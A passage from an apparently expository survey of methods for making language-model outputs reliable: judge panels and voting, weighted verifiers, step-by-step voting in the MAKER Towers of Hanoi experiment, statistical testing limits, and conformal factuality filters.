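In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each convince 75% of judges, and the other 40% each convince 5%. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%. If 40% of all answers are correct and every judge accepts the same 90% of those, voting doesn't change which correct answers are accepted, and the ceiling falls from 56.1% with one judge to 50.0% with the panel. If instead each correct answer convinces 60% of judges, the panel accepts all the correct answers, and the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6%, even though the panel accepts more wrong answers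 than one judge does.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar sent each call to one of the eight language models at random and compared the verdict from one call with the majority verdict from nine.

| | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
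| Effect on the precision ceiling | lower on 61% of tasks | higher on 86% of tasks |
| Change in correct releases | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote could not remove them. Voting barely changed the average ceiling, so the money spent on extra judging was mostly wasted. On GPQA, the judges disagreed more about the wrong answers, and voting raised the average ceiling from 0.569 to 0.638.

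The condition compares majorities, but a builder can require more than a majority. In the example where wrong answers convince 75% of judges, a large panel with a threshold of 80% would reject every wrong answer and accept the 90% of correct answers that convince everyone. If correct answers convinced only 60% of judges, the same threshold would reject every answer. The best threshold therefore depends on how often judges approve correct and wrong answers, which a builder has to measure on labelled examples.

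Extra votes also leave less money for generating more answers. When a judge's call cost as much as generating an answer, always using nine calls did worse than the best use of the same budget, by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. Always using one call did worse by only 0.1 points on MATH-500 but by 2.6 on GPQA.

### Giving better judges more weight

A simple vote gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which combines 33 language model judges and reward models, weights them by their estimated accuracy, and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

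Weaver estimates its checkers' accuracies mostly without labelled answers. Two accurate checkers agree more often than two that guess. If their errors are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones, their rate of agreement depends only on their accuracies and the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from labels on about 1% of the questions, then searches for the accuracies that best fit the agreement between all pairs of checkers. It combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule, so a more accurate checker affects the score more.

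Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the most common answer 72.2%. Choosing answers by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%. Weaver, which weights its checkers' scores, reached 87.7%, close to the 91.9% of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was correct. Part of Weaver's gain over simple averaging came from using different checkers. When both methods used the same ones, weighting added between 2.4 and 10.1 points.

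These gains seem to contradict Kohli, who found that weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's score on the main task only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The results probably differ because Kohli's judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%, while the success rates of Weaver's checkers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting helps a system ignore bad checkers, but it can't produce a correct verdict when an answer fools all the good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that gains diminished as they added checkers with correlated errors.

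Shared errors can also distort the estimates, because two checkers that make the same mistakes agree often and therefore look accurate. Kohli tried an older method that also infers accuracy from agreement, and it scored 70.7% on the main task, worse than a plain majority vote.

Weaver's results also vary with the test. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions. Iyengar applied Weaver's published scores to 646 GPQA questions with answers from an earlier Llama model. The top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a random judge. On MATH-500, Weaver's score did better than the single call, with 86% to 93% against about 81%. The two GPQA results can both be right, because the question sets and generators differed, but a builder can't assume that Weaver's weights will work on a new task.

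### Judges with different evidence

If models from different companies make the same mistakes when they read the same text, it is more promising to give the judges different evidence, as when a program compares an invoice with the purchase order. To check a calculation, one judge could follow the argument while another writes and runs code.

The second check need not be very good. If a first judge accepts 10% of wrong outputs and a second check independently accepts 30%, both will accept only 3%. That is better than using two judges that each accept 10% with a correlation of 0.39, which would both accept 4.5%. The weaker check must still accept most correct outputs, or the system will lose yield.

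Human reviewers may also add useful variety to a panel of models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. However, the comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer. The estimate also treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether two particular people tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli didn't test a panel that mixes people and models. Such a panel would lose much of its advantage if the people saw the models' verdicts first and followed them.

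A builder can measure whether two judges make different mistakes by running both on outputs already known to be wrong. Suppose each judge accepts 100 of 1,000 such outputs. They should accept about 10 of the same outputs if their errors are independent, and about 45 if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so the test is small enough for most teams to run.

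Instead of counting votes, a system can also stop when its components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. A panel of language models could likewise withhold an answer, or pass it to a person, whenever the judges disagree. With Kohli's nine judges on the main task, this rule would release only 32% of the answers. It would raise accuracy from 72.0% to 90.9%, leaving 29 wrong answers among the 319 released.

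## Voting on each step of a million-step task

A panel such as Kohli's votes once, on a finished answer. A system can also vote after every step of a task and discard a mistake before later steps build on it. Long tasks need a check like this because even a low error rate makes them likely to fail. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

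Errors within one long answer aren't independent. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that on most of its tasks, models were more likely to err after earlier mistakes in the same output. Reasoning models made fewer mistakes but showed the same pattern.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The designers of early computers had this problem with vacuum tubes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann calculated how errors build up in a simple memory cell. If the cell has a 1% chance of error in each cycle, its content has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles, little better than a coin toss.

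His remedy was to build everything in triplicate and take the majority output. The component that takes the majority can also fail, with probability ε. If each of the three copies is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong. With ε at 1%, one round of voting cuts an error rate of 10% to 3.7%, and a second cuts it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it close to 1.03% but no lower, because the output can't be more reliable than the last component. There is also a threshold. If ε is 1/6 or more, each round adds more errors than it removes, and the output drifts toward a coin toss.

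In a second design, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. If components failed in 0.5% of operations, a machine with 2,500 tubes needed about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would have made the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He admitted that his calculations relied on the unrealistic assumption that a component fails equally often whatever its inputs and history.

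### One call for each move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start on one of three pegs, in order of size, and the player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

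MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and the next call includes these but none of the earlier history.

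For each move, the system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. An answer is a move and the resulting position, and two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. Ordinary software counts the votes and rarely makes mistakes, so von Neumann's threshold of 1/6 for the counting component is not an obstacle, and the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one.

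MAKER discards an answer without counting it as a vote if it runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, which includes listing each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues at first repaired badly formatted answers, but they noticed that these often came after the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. In one sample, the model misread the top disk on a peg, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and produced contradictory reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

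### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that the right answer has probability p on each vote and that all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. With k = 3, one way for the right answer to win is the sequence right, right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. The odds of a right decision are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and its probability is

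pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

To finish without an error, the system has to get all 1,048,575 decisions right. The table shows the result when p is 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | under 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁶ | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | under 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |
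| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.10 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more calls and changes the task from likely to fail to almost certain to succeed. At this value of p, each extra vote allows a task about 99 times as long with the same risk of failure, so the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The method needs small steps. If each call had to produce 100 moves, two calls would agree only if all 100 matched, and mistakes would make matching answers rare. According to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive, at p = 0.99 the whole task would cost 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

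### The run and its slowest step

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They then calculated what vote lead would give a 95% chance of a flawless run, and how much that run would cost.

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
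| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, because the service that offered the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less dependable. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of success with a lead of three votes, and only 0.6% with a lead of two. The run got every move right and, if the formula is right, took a little over three votes per move on average, or more than three million in all.

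A single flawless run can't confirm a success rate of 98.9%, since a system that succeeds half the time could also produce one. The voting record is better evidence. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts, and the run would have succeeded even under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

But some moves were much harder than average. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This shows that most errors don't repeat, but a sample that small would probably miss a fault affecting only ten moves in a million. If the model had been equally likely to err on every move in the full run, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The actual number was much higher when the software repaired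 malformed answers, and discarding long and malformed answers reduced it.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes to reach a lead of three, so at least eight votes were wrong, although the model normally errs about once in 450 moves. The third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from the bottom up. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some answers then wrote 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the same misreading produced two different answers. This split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win. Extra samples drawn afterwards confirmed that the right answer was the most common.

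MAKER's format check confirmed that every disk was present, but not that the disks on each peg were in order of size. Both wrong positions for that move had disks out of order, so checking the order would have discarded them before the vote and settled the move sooner.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows in general how many model calls such checks can save. It studies tasks in which a mistake leaves no later sign. Without feedback on correctness, the number of calls per step must grow with the logarithm of the task's length and with the inverse square of the right answer's margin over its rival. A perfect check on each step removes the logarithm. For a model that is right 60% of the time, completing a million-step run with a 99% chance of success takes about 230 votes per step. With a perfect check, it would take 1.7 attempts per step. *On the Reliability of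 Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, likewise distinguishes MAKER's random redundancy from checks that establish an answer with certainty.

### Steps that voting can't repair

Separate calls with the same prompt are independent draws, so the danger for MAKER is that p, the chance that a call gives the right answer, varies from step to step. If p is 40% on just one of the million moves, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer for that move only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to less than 2%, in line with the jury theorem. If p were 60%, the same increase in k, the required lead, would raise the chance from 77% to 98%.

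Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of the first kind in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. With n checkers of each colour, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and each call made one move. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, completed the puzzle in 50 runs.

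| Checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | Voting with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The voting system's success depends on whether a puzzle includes a position that the model usually gets wrong. Longer puzzles are therefore not consistently harder, although they would be if every move had the same error rate. The system completed a million moves in one puzzle but failed every time on a 255-move puzzle with 15 checkers per colour, where the model was wrong more than half the time on some moves and almost never on most others.

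LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, samples many answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the disputed move by a vote among those plans. This works because the model often chooses better in a hard position when it reaches that position partway through a plan. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move with 15 checkers right 50% of the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

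The improvement requires more tokens. On the 195-move puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD and 1.5 million with simple voting. LEAD solved the puzzle in 76% of runs, while voting never did. Another drawback is that LEAD fails if all the first votes on a move have the same mistake. On the longest puzzle for GPT-5.2, Pushkin and Abbé had to use 70 first votes per move to make this rare enough.

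These results are evidence against voting on small steps, but less clearly against MAKER as a whole, because the voting system in the comparison didn't discard suspicious answers. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding them would catch errors the model makes confidently. But they report that the main error on the hardest moves was to drop or add a checker in a long row of the same colour, which changes the length of the board. A program that counts the checkers, as MAKER's counts the disks, would reject every such answer, though nobody has reported testing this. If 60% of answers had this fault and the rest were right, counting would raise p from 0.4 to 1 but require two and a half times as many samples.

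Another possible remedy is to mix models. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, unlike the judges in Kohli's panel, whose errors often coincided. But they didn't test a mixed group.

### A known algorithm and ready-made steps

Nobody needs a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, since a short program prints all the moves without error, and language models can write that program. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long series of instructions, and that a puzzle with known answers lets them count every mistake. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the result tells us little about when to use the method, because a builder who can state the rule for every step this exactly should usually put it in code.

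The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the experiment didn't test planning. Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, acknowledges this in its announcement of the result, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), and names planning and generating ideas as the next step.

Most work doesn't come divided into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way. They did try having the system divide problems itself. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, other copies voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this before combining the results. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is a favourable case because it splits in well-known ways and has one exact answer.

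Smaller steps are not always easier. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2, which can program a complex fluid simulation, failed to determine whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones and miscalculated 127 × 82. A system that divides a task into steps this small may still run into one on which the model's usual answer is wrong.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes small steps and voting for business tasks. Its calculations assume that calls with different random seeds err independently and that their wrong answers tend to differ. But *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that one plausible wrong option can attract all of a model's votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* recommends dividing such a step further or giving it to a stronger model, but a builder must first find the step, and unanimous votes don't reveal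 it.

Stronger models may not need tasks split into as many steps, but the available evidence suggests that the trade-off remains. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of competition mathematics problems, solving a whole chain in one call used much less input than solving it step by step, but was less reliable.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct summaries of a contract clause will rarely match word for word, so neither would build up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The component that counts the votes would then make mistakes too. As in von Neumann's circuits, extra votes could not reduce the overall error rate below that component's.

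## Testing and statistical guarantees

Meyerson and colleagues calculated a 98.9% chance that their million-move run would succeed, but the calculation assumed that every move was equally hard. A builder who doubts such an assumption can instead give the whole system, generator and checks together, a set of tasks and count the wrong outputs it releases. The number of tasks needed depends on the error rate the builder wants to establish.

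### How many tests an error rate requires

A system that errs with probability e on each task, independently of the others, completes n tasks without an error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that this probability is only 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Establishing that the error rate is at most one in 100 takes about 300 tasks without an error, and establishing that it is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

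The 5% is the chance that a system with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass by luck. The chance that a system which has passed is worse than the limit is a different number, because it also depends on how good such systems usually are. If one error turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 tasks in all to support the same limit, and with two errors about 63,000. Tasks run before a fault was fixed no longer count, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Only released answers count, so a system that withholds a fifth of its answers needs 37,500 requests to release 30,000 answers.

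Running a language model 30,000 times is usually cheap, but someone has to judge the answers. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The judgments also have to be accurate. If reviewers miss half of all wrong answers, 30,000 answers without a reported error support an upper limit on the error rate of only one in 5,000. Using the system's own check to judge the answers would be pointless, because every released answer has already passed it.

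### The limits for critical software

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors faced the problem of validating extremely reliable systems decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

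They asked what an observer with no other knowledge should conclude when software has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their model, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of working for the next 1,000, and a system that has answered 30,000 questions without an error has about an even chance of answering another 30,000 without one. An observer would have to watch a program work for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of working for a billion more.

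Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA that year. They considered a system allowed to fail on one 10-hour mission in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

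These numbers are so large because the software has to act so often. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second and must get all of them right. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time ones. Many uses of language models resemble it, since a model may draft one report a day and testers can run thousands of drafts in parallel. But testing is again difficult because nobody can judge a report in a tenth of a second.

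Other evidence gives only limited assurance. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability target and nothing else is known about its methods, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, (n + 1)/(n + 2) for n past successes, gives a 92% chance that the next one will too. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the average reached after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

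Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though later readers often credited it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They write that the limit depends on the system and the money available, and that faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. But once testers can run enough cases, the remaining doubt is whether the test equipment is sound and whether the procedure that labels each result right or wrong can be trusted. Language models have created the same problem for ordinary office software.

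A well-funded test can therefore demonstrate an error rate of one in 10,000, but not one in a billion, which would take three billion judged answers, or 250 million hours at five minutes each. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

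### Tests that resemble actual use

The 3/e rule holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the system will receive. An operational profile describes that population by listing the types of task users bring and how often each occurs. A builder can estimate one from usage logs by sorting past requests into types and counting them, and needs to update it as users change their habits.

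Public benchmarks seldom match a particular application's profile. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore, advises using such benchmarks only when they represent the application's context. It also rejects a single pass mark for all applications.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HIP-LLM, a method that incorporates the operational profile. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated profile. This is stricter than accuracy because every task in the series has to succeed.

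HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Within a domain, the estimate for each subdomain also draws on results from the others, which matters most when a subdomain has few test results of its own. Results in coding don't affect the estimate for reading comprehension. The method then averages the estimates, weighting each by that type of task's share of actual use.

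GPT-4o's published scores show why the weights matter. It scored 91% on a set of yes/no reading questions and 55% on a set of school reading exams. If nine in ten of a user's tasks resemble the first set, the model is right about 87% of the time, but if nine in ten resemble the second, it is right only about 59% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers accuracy by only about five points. These scores may be unreliable, because GPT-4o ranks second of the four tested models on the exams in one of the paper's plots but last in its table of scores.

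The "imprecise" part concerns what the tester believed beforehand. Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses earlier belief. A simple prior can be treated as a few imaginary test results. Say a model gets 9 of 10 tasks right. A sceptic who starts from one imaginary success and three failures estimates 10/14, or 71%. An optimist who starts from three successes and one failure estimates 12/14, or 86%. An imprecise method gives the whole range, from 71% to 86%. After 900 successes in 1,000 tasks, the choice of prior would hardly matter, because both testers would estimate about 90%.

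The evaluation gives more support for using HIP-LLM to show uncertainty than to reduce it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated results and the correct profile, the simplest rival method's estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points, and HIP-LLM's estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2. HIP-LLM's range of central estimates lay entirely below the true rate in five of the six combinations of sample size and profile. That range covers only disagreement about the prior, so it isn't a margin of error. HIP-LLM's 90% intervals, which are wider, contained the true rate in all six combinations, as did the simpler methods' 90% intervals.

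The researchers had no usage data for the tests on real models, so they used a stand-in profile that weighted each type of task by the size of its benchmark, which made reading questions 85% of the total. They say this wouldn't be suitable for a real deployment. HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and that the labels for success and failure are perfect. An agent that carries its memory from one task to the next breaks the first assumption, unless the tester counts its whole session as a single trial.

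### A filter with a chosen error rate

Testing measures a system's existing error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works with any predictor, lets the builder choose an error rate and adjusts the system to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their filter deletes the doubtful parts of an answer until the rest is likely to be entirely correct.

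The filter first has a language model split the answer into separate factual claims, then gives each claim a confidence score. The best of the practical scores tested came from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how often the claim reappeared. Before using the filter, the builder needs a calibration set, which is a sample of questions with answers whose claims people have marked true or false.

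For each calibration answer, the builder records the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones. If n is the number of calibration answers and α is the share of future answers that may contain an error, the builder sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the threshold for all new answers. The filter deletes every claim that doesn't exceed it, and a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

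With nine calibration answers and an α of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If each answer's highest score for a false claim is, in ascending order, 0.00, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.85, the threshold is 0.62. The table applies this threshold to an invented answer about Marie Curie.

| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.96 | Yes | Kept |
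| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.93 | Yes | Kept |
| She moved to Paris in 1891 | 0.58 | Yes | Deleted |
| She had three daughters | 0.35 | No | Deleted |

The filter removes the false claim, since she had two daughters, but it also removes a true one.

If the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore falls in the first eight places with probability 8/10, and the threshold then removes every false claim. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also gives the general upper limit for conformal prediction, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with many calibration examples the filter can't be much stricter than the builder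 asked.

The guarantee holds even with random scores, but the threshold would then be so high that the filter would remove most of the text. A false claim that the model repeats in every sample gets a high score. If this happens often in the calibration set, the filter can meet the guarantee only by deleting almost everything.

Very low error rates require many labels here too. When α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the position k lies beyond the end of the list, and the guarantee holds only if the system deletes the whole answer. Allowing an error in at most one answer in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 labelled answers. This is about a third of the number the 3/e rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker.

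### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the filtered answer contains no false claim with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions. A builder has only one calibration set, and the probability for that set may be above or below the average. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions in half, calibrating on one half and measuring on the other. The share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. Some of that variation comes from measuring on only 25 questions, and it should shrink as the sets grow.

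The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of question separately. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are about well-known people. A filter that is right on 90% of those and only 40% of the rest is right on 80% overall, but for a user who asks mainly about obscure people, it would be right only about 40% of the time.

"Correct" also has a special meaning here, since an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. Suppose a filter empties 50 answers out of 100 and leaves an error in 20 of the others. It meets its 80% target, but only 30 of the 50 answers that still have text are right. If a system retried whenever the filter returned nothing, only 60% of the answers its users received would be right, and the guarantee would not apply to them.

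Whoever labels the calibration set decides which claims count as true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by hand after finding many errors in crowd-workers' labels, and they accepted subjective statements as correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates the score that ranks claims from the function that decides whether they are true, and suggests that a pre-trained language model could serve as that function. This saves labour, but the guarantee then applies to the model's judgements. Any false claim the model approves counts as true, both when the builder sets the threshold and when the builder measures the result.

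### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three data sets. Without the filter, only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Raising this to about 80% required deleting roughly half the claims. On general questions from Google users, about three-quarters of the answers were already correct, and deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting only about 10% of the steps.

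The cuts removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than everything from a few. The model's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his birth date and a claim about award nominations, but it kept his profession, his newspaper and his teaching, so a reader would still find it useful.

The mathematics results are less reassuring. In one example, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i. It got the second power wrong, and therefore the sum. The filter removed both errors, but the correct working it left for the other two powers doesn't answer the question. Deleting steps can also leave a conclusion without the argument for it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) attributes these problems to the original method's testing of each claim independently against the reference. That does little harm in a biography, but a line in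 a proof can be true and still not follow from the lines that remain.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would make fewer false claims, so fewer would need to be deleted. The trade-off would remain, because it depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones.

### Guarantees for groups, and for changed data

Much of the work since then has tried to improve on guarantees that hold only on average across questions. The direct way is to calibrate each group of questions separately. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds within each group, whatever scores the filter uses. But with α at 5%, every group needs at least 19 labelled answers before the filter can keep anything, and many more before the threshold is stable. Someone also has to define the groups beforehand, and the guarantee doesn't cover any group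 they leave out.

Another approach varies the threshold with features of the question, so the filter can be strict on obscure topics and lenient on familiar ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports that this makes results more reliable within subgroups than a single threshold does, often with a better trade-off between reliability and the size of the output. But statisticians have shown that, without assumptions about the data, no method, including this one, can guarantee an error rate for every individual question and still give informative answers.

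Changed data are a more serious problem, because they break the exchangeability condition itself. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this directly by setting the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering the output of an open-source model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scores based on whether a reference text supports the claim seemed to withstand the change, but they had much less power, which is roughly how much correct material the filter keeps.

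The result fits Iyengar's finding that a check has to be measured again whenever the generator changes. It also limits what a builder can promise about a commercial model, because the supplier may update the model without notice. New users, a new product or a news event can also change the questions people ask. The filter's output would not reveal either change, because the threshold stays the same and the text reads as well as before.

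### Withholding a verdict and asking a person

A user who receives an answer wants to know how often the system's non-empty answers are right. Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2025) gives such a guarantee for language models that judge which of two answers to the same request is better. The system releases a verdict only if the judge is confident enough. The guarantee is that released verdicts agree with human preferences at a rate the builder has chosen, such as 80%.

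To estimate confidence, the system has the judge imitate several people, each time showing it a few examples of one person's preferences and asking for a verdict. If the verdicts mostly agree, confidence is high. The builder then uses comparisons labelled by real people to set the confidence threshold for releasing a verdict, starting with the strictest setting and relaxing it step by step. At each step, the builder counts the released verdicts and how many of them disagree with the human labels, then calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. The builder stops before that upper limit passes the target.

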